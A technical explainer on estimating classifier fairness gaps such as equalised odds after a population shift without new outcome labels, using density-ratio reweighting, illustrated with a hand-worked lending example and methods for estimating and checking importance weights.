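# Estimating group fairness after a population shift, without new labels, by density-ratio reweighting

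## Fairness measures, population shift and importance weights

A classifier is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or flag a surgical patient for extra care. Group fairness measures compare how a classifier treats different groups, usually by their rates of acceptance or error. Many of these measures require each person's eventual outcome, which is known only later. Credit outcomes take 12–36 months to arrive, while fraud outcomes take 30–180 days, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

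The population a model is applied to also changes over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and applied them to cases through 2023, 1.74 million in all. The share of cases involving women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. For all three, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew, as did the difference in specificity, the share of people without the complication whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. A single fairness check in 2013 would have missed this. The hospitals could have noticed within weeks because outcomes are known after 30 days, but a mortgage lender would have to wait years for its outcomes.

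Estimates based on the outcomes recorded so far can be badly wrong, because some outcomes take time to appear. A two-year-old mortgage that has not defaulted counts as a good loan in the lender's data, though it may yet default, so young loans look safer than they are. In *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026), classifiers trained on such provisional labels predicted default rates that were too low for the six youngest yearly cohorts, with a median error of 59–66%. Yin and colleagues correct for this by estimating, from older cohorts, what share of the eventual outcomes should have appeared by now. The correction cut the error by 73% in tests on small-business loans and by 91% in tests on federal civil cases. But it needs some outcomes to work with, and last month's applicants have none. Reweighting can be used in that situation because it takes old records with known outcomes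 and gives more weight to those that resemble the new population.

### Rates, criteria and gaps

X denotes a person's features (income, credit history, blood tests), A the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the classifier's decision. In lending, Y = 1 means that the person would repay and Ŷ = 1 that the lender accepts. Credit-risk papers often code default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan warn that this is a frequent source of confusion.

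Three rates matter for each group a:

- acceptance rate, AR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)
- true positive rate, TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the share of people who would repay who get the loan
- false positive rate, FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the share of people who would default who get it anyway

Independence, or demographic parity, holds when the decision is statistically independent of the group, which for a yes-or-no decision means AR(a) = AR(b) for every pair of groups. Separation, or equalised odds, holds when the decision is independent of the group given the true outcome, which means TPR(a) = TPR(b) and FPR(a) = FPR(b). A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates, so independence has one gap per pair of groups and separation has two.

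The criteria are linked through prevalence, the share π(a) of group a with a positive outcome:

AR(a) = π(a) · TPR(a) + (1 − π(a)) · FPR(a)

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so separation holds. If 70% of group a and 50% of group b would repay, the acceptance rates are 0.62 and 0.50, and independence fails by 12 percentage points. Whether independence or separation matters more is a moral question as much as a technical one. *Classification* describes a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. Independence holds, but the second group ends up with a worse track record. Separation guards against this by treating the outcome as a sign of merit, so it helps little where the outcome itself reflects past injustice.

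Published gaps can seldom be compared directly, because papers summarize them differently. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) adds the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports, in its experiments, the largest distance between any group's rate and the rate for everyone. Suppose two groups differ by 0.06 in true positive rate and 0.02 in false positive rate. The sum is 0.08 if each pair of groups counts once. The largest distance is 0.054 if one group supplies 90% of the people at each outcome, but 0.03 if the groups are equal in size. Reporting the two gaps separately, with their signs, avoids the problem.

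### What the old and new records contain

The labelled records come from the training population and contain X, A and Y. The records from the deployment population, the people the classifier is now used on, contain X and often A, but not Y. Anyone with access to the classifier can compute Ŷ for both sets.

If the new records include group membership, the independence gap can be calculated by subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's, with no weights and no assumption about how the population changed. The only difficulty is sampling noise, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows can produce false alarms in small groups. In a group of 100 people with an acceptance rate near one half, the standard error of that rate is 5 percentage points.

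Separation requires outcomes, because both of its rates condition on Y. The new records show how many people in group b the lender accepted, but not how many of them will repay or how many of the rejected would have. The old records include outcomes, but only for the old population. They can also contain too few people with the relevant outcome in a group to estimate its rates precisely. In the 2013 test data of Davis and colleagues, only about 1% of patients died and few patients were women. The estimated difference between women and men in the true positive rate for death after surgery was 0.086, with a 95% interval from −0.225 to 0.215.

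A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but usually never learns whether rejected applicants would have. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If neither the delay nor the selection of labels that arrive depends on the model or on the label, an evaluation on the available labels is only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the evaluation is also biased. A lender's training population may therefore be past borrowers rather than past applicants.

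All of this applies beyond fairness. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026 as non-binding advice to banks, lists comparing model outputs with real-world outcomes as a component of validation. It also recommends monitoring for changes in clients and market conditions. A bank that follows this advice can see a change in its clients before it sees their outcomes.

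### The importance-weighting identity

Let S stand for the training population and T for deployment, and let z = (x, a, y) be a complete record. The density ratio, or importance weight, of a record is

w(z) = p_T(z) / p_S(z)

that is, how much more common this kind of record is in deployment than in training. For any quantity h that one can compute from a record, the average over the deployment population equals a weighted average over the training population:

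E_T[h] = Σ p_T(z) h(z) = Σ p_S(z) · [p_T(z) / p_S(z)] · h(z)

= E_S[w h]

The sums run over all kinds of record, and integrals replace them for continuous features. The identity follows from multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(z). The division is valid only under overlap, which means that every kind of record found in deployment must also occur in training (p_S(z) > 0 wherever p_T(z) > 0). If a tenth of deployment applicants are of a kind that the old records never contained, the right-hand side omits them, and the average weight is 0.9 when it should be 1 (the identity with h = 1). The estimate also loses precision when overlap nearly fails. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the ratio can diverge where the training density is small. A few huge weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted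 records that would give about the same precision.

A true positive rate is a ratio of two averages of this kind, so weighting the numerator and the denominator gives its deployment value.

The weights are simplest when only the sizes of the groups change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) gives each group's weight as its new share divided by its old share. For the veterans' hospitals, every woman's record gets a weight of 11.5/7.6, or about 1.51, and every man's gets 88.5/92.4, or about 0.96. Since all women get the same weight, it cancels out of any rate computed among women, and likewise for men. A change in group sizes alone can therefore change a model's overall accuracy but not its gap in independence or separation. The widening gaps that Davis and colleagues found in their original, unchanged models must come from changes within the groups.

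### Covariate shift and prevalence shift

The identity holds for any change that respects overlap, but the weight depends on y, and nobody has observed y in deployment. Splitting the weight shows exactly what is missing:

w(x, a, y) = [p_T(x, a) / p_S(x, a)] · [p_T(y | x, a) / p_S(y | x, a)]

Both sets of records contain x and a, so one can estimate the first factor. The second compares the chance of repayment for the same kind of applicant before and after the shift, and one cannot estimate it because the deployment records don't include repayment. Covariate shift is the assumption that the second factor equals 1, meaning that the mix of features and groups changes but the chance of each outcome given features and group stays the same. For example, suppose a lender advertises in a new city and draws younger applicants. The assumption holds if young applicants with a given income and credit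 history repay as often as such applicants did before.

The weight also splits the other way round:

w(x, a, y) = [p_T(a, y) / p_S(a, y)] · [p_T(x | a, y) / p_S(x | a, y)]

Under group-specific prevalence shift, the share of positive outcomes changes within groups, but people with a given outcome and group have the same distribution of features as before, so the second factor is 1. Epidemics often fit this pattern, since more patients are ill but they have the usual symptoms. The remaining factor involves unseen outcomes, but it can still be recovered. Under this assumption, the new features in group a follow a mixture of two known distributions, those of old positives and old negatives, and only the mixing share is unknown.

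Chen and colleagues state both assumptions within each group, as here. Many papers on accuracy leave the group out. Their assumptions are different, since repayment rates given income alone may change only because the groups' shares change.

The two assumptions have different consequences for fairness. Under prevalence shift, a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on the distribution of features among people with a given outcome and group, which stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) finds that equalised odds therefore needs no adaptation, while demographic parity can change. In the earlier example, if the share of group b who would repay falls from 50% to 40%, group b's acceptance rate falls from 0.50 to 0.44 and the independence gap grows from 0.12 to 0.18, but separation still holds. Under covariate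 shift, the acceptance rate and the true and false positive rates can all change.

An analyst cannot usually hedge by assuming both. Within a group, Bayes' rule gives

p(y=1 | x) / p(y=0 | x) = [p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0)] · π / (1 − π)

Unless the features reveal the outcome with certainty, π stays fixed whenever the left side and the first factor on the right both do, and then nothing has changed within the group. If something has changed, the assumptions can't otherwise both hold, so the analyst has to choose between them.

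### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose the deployment records show 200 applicants from group b, of whom the classifier accepts 100. In one possible world, 80 of the accepted applicants and 20 of the rejected ones would repay, so the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2. In another, 50 of the accepted and 50 of the rejected would repay, so both rates are 0.5. The old and new records are the same in both worlds, so any procedure returns the same estimate in both. In at least one of them, its estimate of the true positive rate is therefore off by at least 0.15, however much unlabelled data it has.

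Singh and colleagues note that the problem of learning a fair and accurate classifier for a new population also cannot be solved in general without further assumptions. They add that even when the assumptions determine a classifier's error rate in the new population, they may not determine its fairness. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects similar older results. Under covariate shift, learning is not guaranteed to succeed even if a single rule is accurate in both populations; the two sets of unlabelled records must also be close to each other.

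One also cannot check the assumption against the data at hand. New features can show whether the mix of applicants has changed, but not whether similar applicants still repay at the old rate. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a simulated example from mental health, where monitors on 22 input features produced no reliable signal while the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Even when outcomes arrive, they may not be enough to check the assumption. In the loan data of *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), the recorded default rate was 15.6% for 2013 loans and 23.3% for 2016 loans. Without loan terms or a date for the outcome snapshot, the audit could not separate a real change in borrowers from differences in how far the loans were through their terms. The case for assuming covariate shift or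 prevalence shift therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the population changed.

### Choosing the deployment window

Somebody has to decide whether "the deployment population" means last month's applicants, last year's or everyone since launch. Each choice gives a different p_T, so the weights differ and the estimated fairness gap may too. For example, if a classifier's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for group a than for group b for six months and 20 points lower for the next six, with steady numbers of applicants from each group, the gap over the year is zero.

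In *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026) tested how much measuring over a long window can understate unfairness. They built data streams from standard benchmarks, including the Adult census data on income, and introduced deliberate changes. When the disadvantaged sex switched, the demographic parity gap over the full stream was 3.12 percentage points. When they split that stream at the breaks found by a change detector and averaged the absolute gaps of the pieces, the result was 28.42 points. Splitting at the true break points gave 28.43.

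Fixed-length windows are a poor substitute because short ones turn noise into apparent unfairness and long ones mix periods that differ. On a modified dataset of student grades, changing only the length and overlap of the windows moved one classifier's equal opportunity score (the gap in true positive rates) between roughly 0.02 and 0.09. On the stream with the mildest change, however, the detector found no break, and the resulting demographic parity gap was 1.04, compared with 2.07 for the true segments. The detector also looks for breaks in group membership and outcomes together. A lender still waiting for repayments would have to run it on features, groups and decisions instead, and would miss any break that appears only in who repays.

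The training window involves a similar choice. Yin and colleagues score mortgages on whether they default within seven years, so the newest loans with complete outcomes are seven years old. Shortening the horizon to two years brings in more recent borrowers but changes Y to default within two years.

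## A lending example worked by hand

Under covariate shift, a lender can estimate separation by reweighting its old records. With two groups and one feature, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The weighted rates

As a ratio of two averages over the deployment population, the true positive rate of group a is

TPR(a) = E_T[Ŷ · Y · 1(A = a)] / E_T[Y · 1(A = a)]

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The importance-weighting identity turns each average into a weighted average over the training population. Under covariate shift the weight is w(x, a) = p_T(x, a) / p_S(x, a). Replacing the averages with sums over the old records gives the estimators:

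TPR(a) ≈ Σ w·Ŷ / Σ w, with both sums over old records in group a that have Y = 1

FPR(a) ≈ Σ w·Ŷ / Σ w, with both sums over old records in group a that have Y = 0

Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that these ratios are correct under covariate shift, provided the decision depends only on features, group and chance. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) derive the same ratio in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* for sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate, when a model tested in several studies is applied to a new patient population.

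The size of the group drops out of both ratios. The weight splits into a factor for the group's size and a factor for its mix of features:

w(x, a) = [p_T(a) / p_S(a)] · [p_T(x | a) / p_S(x | a)]

The size factor is the same for every record in group a, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. An analyst therefore only has to compare group a's new features with its old ones. A change in group sizes alone, like the change in the share of women in the veterans' hospitals, changes neither gap.

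Suppose a prejudiced lender approved half as many applicants from one group as from another but chose them at random within each group. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the lender's records would still give the correct true positive gap for all applicants. The gap becomes distorted when selection also depends on features. Kallus and Zhou consider this the usual case, because unequal treatment mostly works through features that stand in for the group.

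### Two groups and one feature

The following example is a constructed one, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A lender has 1,000 old records from each of groups a and b. The only feature is a credit score, which is high for half of each group and low for the other half. Of applicants with high scores 80% repay, and of those with low scores 20% do. The classifier accepts everyone with a high score and nobody else. Each group's old records look like this:

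| Score | Decision | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accept | 400 | 100 |
| Low | Reject | 100 | 400 |

Both groups have a true positive rate of 400/500 = 0.8, a false positive rate of 100/500 = 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 0.5, so every gap between them is zero.

In deployment, group a has the same score distribution as before, but only 20% of group b's applicants now have high scores. Repayment rates at each score stay the same, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Group a's weights are all 1. In group b, a record with a high score gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and one with a low score gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

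| Group b record | Old count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, repays | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| High score, defaults | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Low score, repays | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Low score, defaults | 400 | 1.6 | 640 |

Group b's estimated true positive rate is 160/(160 + 160) = 0.5, and its false positive rate is 40/(40 + 640) = 0.059. The weighted counts match those expected among 1,000 new applicants from group b: 200 with high scores, of whom 160 repay, and 800 with low scores, of whom 160 repay.

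The true positive gap has therefore grown from 0 to 0.3, and the false positive gap from 0 to 0.141. The independence gap, which the lender can calculate directly from the new decisions, is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It matches the true positive gap only by coincidence. The lender still treats applicants with the same score the same way, but half of group b's repayers now have low scores, up from a fifth before, and the lender rejects all of them.

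Kallus and Zhou give a rule for the direction of such changes. The true positive rate rises if accepted repayers have a higher average weight than rejected repayers, and falls if they have a lower one. Here accepted repayers average 0.4 and rejected repayers 1.6, so it falls. The false positive rate also falls, because accepted defaulters have a lower average weight than rejected defaulters.

If group b also grows from half of all applicants to three quarters, its weights become 0.6 and 2.4, and its true positive rate is 240/(240 + 240), which is still 0.5. Changing the group sizes doesn't affect the gap between two groups' rates, but it can change other measures of unfairness. The largest distance between a group's rate and the rate for everyone, which Singh and colleagues report, rises from 0.183 to 0.197 because the rate for everyone depends on how many people each group contributes.

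The estimate is also less precise than you would expect from the number of records. Group b's 500 old repayers have an effective sample size of 320, so the standard error of its true positive rate is about 0.028, compared with 0.018 for the old unweighted rate. That is still small compared with a gap of 0.3, but it leaves out the error from estimating the weights, which the analyst must do in practice.

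A gap of 0.3 is large compared with those found in some credit data. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap in true positive rates by race ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08 across test years and varied most under simulated recessions. But a gap can open in deployment even when a method has equalised true positive rates on the training data. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied two such methods to German credit records, sampled so that the training and deployment populations differed. The gap between men and women in deployment tended to grow with the size of the shift.

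### Weighting the whole rate

The numerator and denominator of each rate both need to be weighted so that they describe the new population. Group b had 500 repayers per 1,000 applicants before the shift and has 320 after it, so its true positive rate is 160/320 = 0.5. Weighting only the accepted applicants and dividing by the old count of repayers gives 160/500 = 0.32. The same mistake with non-repayers gives a false positive rate of 40/500 = 0.08 instead of 40/680 = 0.059.

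Weighting only the numerator can give an impossible rate. If group b's share of high scores had risen to 90%, the weights would be 1.8 and 0.2, and the true positive rate would come out as 720/500 = 1.44. Weighting the denominator too gives 720/(720 + 20) = 0.973. With the same non-negative weights in the numerator and denominator, the rate is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

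Group size cancels only if both the numerator and the denominator are weighted. If the calculation weights only the numerator, the estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.48 when group b grows to three quarters of applicants, even though the lender treats group b the same as before.

### Old records that cover only approved loans

The example assumes that the lender knows the outcomes for 500 low-scoring applicants in each group. A lender that had always used the same rule would have rejected all of them. It would then have outcomes only for applicants the rule accepts, so both rates would be 1 for both groups, whatever the weights. To evaluate a rule, the lender needs outcomes for some of the applicants it rejects, for example from a time when the lender was less strict.

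Records with outcomes for only some applicants can be enough if the lender knows how those applicants were selected. Suppose an earlier policy approved everyone with a high score and a random quarter of those with low scores. Group b's records with outcomes would then include 400 repayers with high scores but only 25 with low scores. The weights of 0.4 and 1.6 would give a true positive rate of 160/(160 + 40) = 0.8, which is too high. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows that the density ratio should also be divided by the chance that a record of that kind has an outcome. Records with low scores then get a weight of 1.6/0.25 = 6.4, and the estimate is 160/(160 + 160) = 0.5 again.

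This correction requires that, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. It fails if loan officers relied on unrecorded interview impressions that predict repayment. Kallus and Zhou point out that applicants can cause the same problem, because some take a loan elsewhere, and those with better offers may be better risks.

Multiplying two weights can also work poorly in practice. Ulichney and Coston tested the approach for estimating a model's overall error, not its fairness, on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. They simulated the outcomes so they knew the true error. The estimates were biased when they corrected only for the change in patients, only for the missing outcomes, or for both by multiplying the two estimated weights. A version that also used predicted errors had the least bias in the hospitals whose patients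 differed from the training population.

Ignoring how past loans were approved can make an unfair classifier look fair. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group, with past approvals that depended on applicants' number of bank accounts and missed payments. When the credit score cutoffs gave both groups the same true positive rate among approved loans, at any level between 0.58 and 0.95, the disadvantaged group had a lower true positive rate among all applicants. Using reweighted rates to set the cutoffs made them less strict for that group.

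Kallus and Zhou also applied the weighted rates to real records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk police programme. They trained a model to predict which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon were innocent, and set it to target 11% of the innocent people stopped in every racial group. They then reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for people of other races and 20% for white Hispanic people. The totals for each race cancel, so these differences come entirely from where people of each race live and where the police stop them.

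Nobody can check those estimates, because the police did not search the people they never stopped. The weights also assume that, within a race and precinct, everything else on the stop form would look the same for residents in general as for the people stopped. This assumption is hard to accept for the officer's reasons for suspicion, which exist only if there was a stop. The results are good evidence that equal error rates among people stopped need not hold across the city, but weaker evidence about how large the differences would be.

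### Weights that ignore the group

Suppose the lender in the constructed example pools the two equal-sized groups and computes weights from the score alone. The share of high scores among all applicants has fallen from 50% to 35%, so the weights are 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 for a high score and 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 for a low one. The groups have identical old records and now identical weights, so they get the same estimates, including a true positive rate of 280/(280 + 130) = 0.683.

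| Estimate | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, weights by group | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| True positive rate, pooled weights | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0 |
| False positive rate, weights by group | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.141 |
| False positive rate, pooled weights | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |

The pooled weights are wrong for both groups. They change group a's rates even though group a has not changed, and they change group b's rates too little. They would be right for a group only if its own mix of scores had changed in the same proportions as the whole population's.

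This error is easy to miss because pooled weights can be exactly right for the population as a whole. In the example, repayment depends on the score and not on the group, so covariate shift holds whether or not the covariates include group membership. Among 1,000 new applicants from each group there are 820 repayers, and the lender accepts 560 of them, a rate of 0.683. An analyst who checked the pooled weights against the classifier's overall performance would find no error.

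Acceptance rates provide a better check because the lender can observe them in the new records. Each group's weighted acceptance rate should match its observed rate. Pooled weights give 0.35 for both groups, but the observed rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Weights computed by group match both observed rates. Passing this check does not prove that the weights are right, because a real lender has many features that could shift among accepted or rejected applicants without changing the acceptance rate.

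The check needs group membership in both sets of records, which lenders may not have. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) consider a mobile-money lender that expands from one East African country to another and knows its customers' age and sex in only one of them. They cannot compute the ratio within each group without group membership in both countries, so they start from weights based on features alone. They then adjust the weights to try to train a model whose average scores are similar across groups. The unadjusted weights would not be a safe basis for estimating separation. Where both sets of records include the group, the weights should use it, as in the definition of covariate shift that Rezaei and colleagues adopt.

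### When repayment changes too

Suppose the weights are right but the assumption is wrong. Group b's share of high scores falls to 20% as before, and repayment among its low-scoring applicants also falls, from 20% to 10%. Of 1,000 new applicants from group b, 160 with high scores and 80 with low scores will repay. The true positive rate is 160/240 = 0.667, so the gap with group a is 0.133. The estimates stay at 0.5 for the true positive rate and 0.3 for the gap, because they use the old repayment rate for low scores.

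The error can't be detected from the unlabelled records, because they show 200 applicants with high scores, all accepted, and 800 with low scores, all rejected, whether or not repayment fell. If repayment among low scorers had fallen to 5%, the true positive rate would be 160/200 = 0.8 and the gap would be zero, but the new records and the estimate would be the same.

The gap shrinks here because group b's finances have worsened. Fewer of its rejected applicants would have repaid, so fewer rejections count as mistakes. The true positive gap can therefore shrink even when the group with the lower rate is worse off.

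Reweighting can also understate the gap. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that many methods for estimating performance without new labels assume covariate shift, and it studies cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. Suppose group b's applicants have not changed, but a faulty data feed records 300 of every 500 high scores as low. The lender again sees 20% high scores and computes the same weights. But it now rejects those 300 applicants, 240 of whom would repay. Group b's true positive rate is 160/500 = 0.32, so the actual gap is 0.48, while the reweighted estimate is 0.3.

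*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit for accuracy. Unless the classifier is restricted, its accuracy in the new population can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each outcome given the features. The paper gives an example in which the same records are compatible with both covariate shift and a change in prevalence, but the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

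The two assumptions also give different results for the lending example. Under group-specific prevalence shift, group b's true and false positive rates would still be 0.8 and 0.2, by the result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. At least 20% of its applicants would then have high scores, and a share of exactly 20% would mean that nobody in group b will repay, which a lender would have good reason to doubt. Unlabelled records can therefore sometimes make one assumption implausible, though this does not establish the other.

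Ulichney and Coston ran simulations in which the chance of each outcome given the features differed between the two populations, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased as the difference grew.

The weights imply that 32% of group b's new applicants will repay, but the true figure in the first scenario is 24%. If a credit bureau could supply that 24%, the lender would know that something was wrong. Steingrimsson and colleagues describe a correction that multiplies everyone's odds of a positive outcome by the same factor, chosen to match the known overall share of positive outcomes. In the example, this cuts the odds of repayment by about 42% and raises the estimated true positive rate from 0.5 to 0.58, compared with a true value of 0.667. The estimate is still too low because the correction spreads the decline over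 all of group b's applicants, when only those with low scores had become less likely to repay.

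## Estimating the weights, and when they become unstable

In the lending example, the weights came from counting how many old and new applicants had each score. Counting stops working when records have many features. With 20 yes-or-no features, over a million kinds of record are possible, and most of them will be missing from the old data, the new data or both. The analyst then needs a model to estimate the density ratio.

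### From a classifier's odds to a weight

One method needs only ordinary classification software:

1. Put a group's old and new records together, and label each record "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier to predict this label from the features. This is a second classifier, separate from the one whose fairness is in question, and it does not use the outcomes.
3. For each old record, take the predicted probability q that it is new and compute the odds, q / (1 − q).
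4. Multiply the odds by the number of old records divided by the number of new ones.

In symbols, with n_S old and n_T new records,

w(x) ≈ (n_S / n_T) · q(x) / (1 − q(x))

*A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to derive the density ratio. With n_T new records and n_S old ones, the ratio of new to old records with features x is n_T·p_T(x) to n_S·p_S(x). Multiplying this by n_S / n_T gives p_T(x) / p_S(x).

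Suppose the lender has 1,000 old records from group b, 500 with high scores and 500 with low scores, and 500 new ones, 100 with high scores and 400 with low scores. The odds that a high-scoring record is new are 100/500 = 0.2, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives the weight of 0.4 found earlier. For low scores the odds are 400/500 = 0.8 and the weight is 1.6. The sample-size factor is the same for every record, so it cancels from the true and false positive rates. Including it is still useful because correct weights average 1 over the old records, so an average far from 1 is a warning that the estimated weights are wrong.

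The classifier's probabilities must be right, but it need not be accurate at telling old records from new ones. If the population has not changed, nothing distinguishes the two, and the best possible classifier gives every record the same probability and hence a weight of 1. If a classifier separates them perfectly, the populations don't overlap, which is a problem for reweighting. A classifier that has memorised its training data will classify the old records as old and give them weights near zero, so the analyst should compute each record's weight with a model that did not train on it.

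Fitting one classifier to both groups can hide a gap between them. Suppose the analyst trains a logistic regression on the lending example, with 1,000 old and 1,000 new records per group, and includes the score and the group but not their interaction. The ratio of the low-score weight to the high-score weight must then be the same in both groups. The best fit puts this ratio at about 1.9, but the true ratio is 1 in group a and 4 in group b. The estimated true positive rate is 0.68 in both groups, so the gap of 0.3 disappears, almost exactly as it did with pooled weights, even though the model includes the group. The acceptance-rate check would detect this error too, and training a separate classifier for each group avoids it.

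Estimating the old and new densities separately and dividing one by the other can be inaccurate when there are many features, because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions and dividing by a badly estimated small number increases the error. Kanamori and colleagues compared this approach with direct methods on simulated data with a known true ratio, using 100 old records, 1,000 new ones and between 1 and 20 features. The error from dividing two estimated densities rose sharply with the number of features, while the classifier method and two other direct methods had much smaller errors.

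### Fitting the ratio directly

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Kanamori and colleagues introduced, skips the classifier and fits the weights themselves. The aim is a function ŵ that is as close as possible to the true ratio w, in average squared error over the old population. That error contains the unknown w, but only in a harmless way. Expanding the square gives

½ E_S[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_S[ŵ²] − E_S[ŵ·w] + a constant

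and by the importance-weighting identity, E_S[ŵ·w] is simply E_T[ŵ]. The method therefore minimises

J = ½ (average of ŵ² over old records) − (average of ŵ over new records)

which the analyst can compute without knowing w. In group b of the lending example, with one weight for each score level, this is

J = ½ (0.5·w_high² + 0.5·w_low²) − (0.2·w_high + 0.8·w_low)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 0.5·w_high = 0.2 and 0.5·w_low = 0.8, so the weights are 0.4 and 1.6 again.

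With many features, Kanamori and colleagues build ŵ from up to 100 bell-shaped bumps. They centre the bumps on randomly chosen new records because the ratio tends to be large where new records are common. LSIF finds the bump heights that minimise J plus a penalty on large heights, with no height below zero. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, solves a set of linear equations and then changes any negative heights to zero. It gave qualitatively similar results to LSIF and was more stable numerically. In the simulations, uLSIF was about as accurate as the classifier method and roughly five times faster, including the time to choose the bump width and penalty strength by cross-validation. A third direct method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), uses the same kind of function but a logarithmic measure of fit, and forces the weights to average 1. Researchers have also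 derived weights from mixture models of the features.

These methods can give similar weights where records are plentiful but very different ones where records are scarce. Logistic regression on the raw features makes the weight an exponential function of the features, so the weight keeps growing as a record moves further in the direction of the new population. A weight modelled as a sum of bumps instead falls towards zero away from their centres. The weights are largest in regions with few old records, where there is too little data to tell which estimate is right.

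### When a few records carry the estimate

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old records, and 10 of them are of a kind, say self-employed applicants, that makes up 40% of the deployment population. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 0.4/0.01 = 40, and each of the other 990 gets 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (10 · 40² + 990 · 0.61²) ≈ 61

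The lender's 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones. For a rate near one half, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 without weights. When the weights average 1, the formula equals the number of records divided by one plus the variance of the weights. Here the variance is about 15.

Unstable weights affect separation more than an overall rate, because each of separation's rates uses only records from one group with one outcome. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 records are repayers from group b, two of these are self-employed, and the weights are as before. The effective sample size for group b's true positive rate is then 16. If the classifier accepts 80% of group b's other repayers, the estimated rate is 0.52, 0.70 or 0.87, depending on whether it accepts neither, one or both of the self-employed repayers. The gap between the groups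 also includes the noise in the other group's rate. An analyst should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for each group and outcome, because the figure for the whole dataset will make these rates look more reliable than they are.

A shift can have this effect even without a rare kind of applicant. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both populations. If the means differ by one standard deviation, the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of records. If they differ by two, it is about 2%. Small shifts in several features add up, so ten independent features that each move by half a standard deviation leave only about 8%. If the new population is more spread out, with a variance at least twice the old one, the variance of the weights is infinite. The effective sample size computed from any dataset is still finite, and it may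 look adequate until the dataset includes a record from the sparse region.

The effective sample size also fails to detect a complete lack of overlap. If the lender had no self-employed applicants in its old records, the remaining 990 would all have a weight of 0.6. Their effective sample size would be 990, the highest possible, even though the estimate would leave out 40% of the deployment population. The only sign of the problem would be the average weight, which would be 0.6 instead of 1. Methods that force the average to 1, such as KLIEP, remove this sign. It is therefore safer to check the new records too. If the classifier that separates old from new records gives a large share of the new ones a probability near 1 of being new, the old data contains little information about those people.

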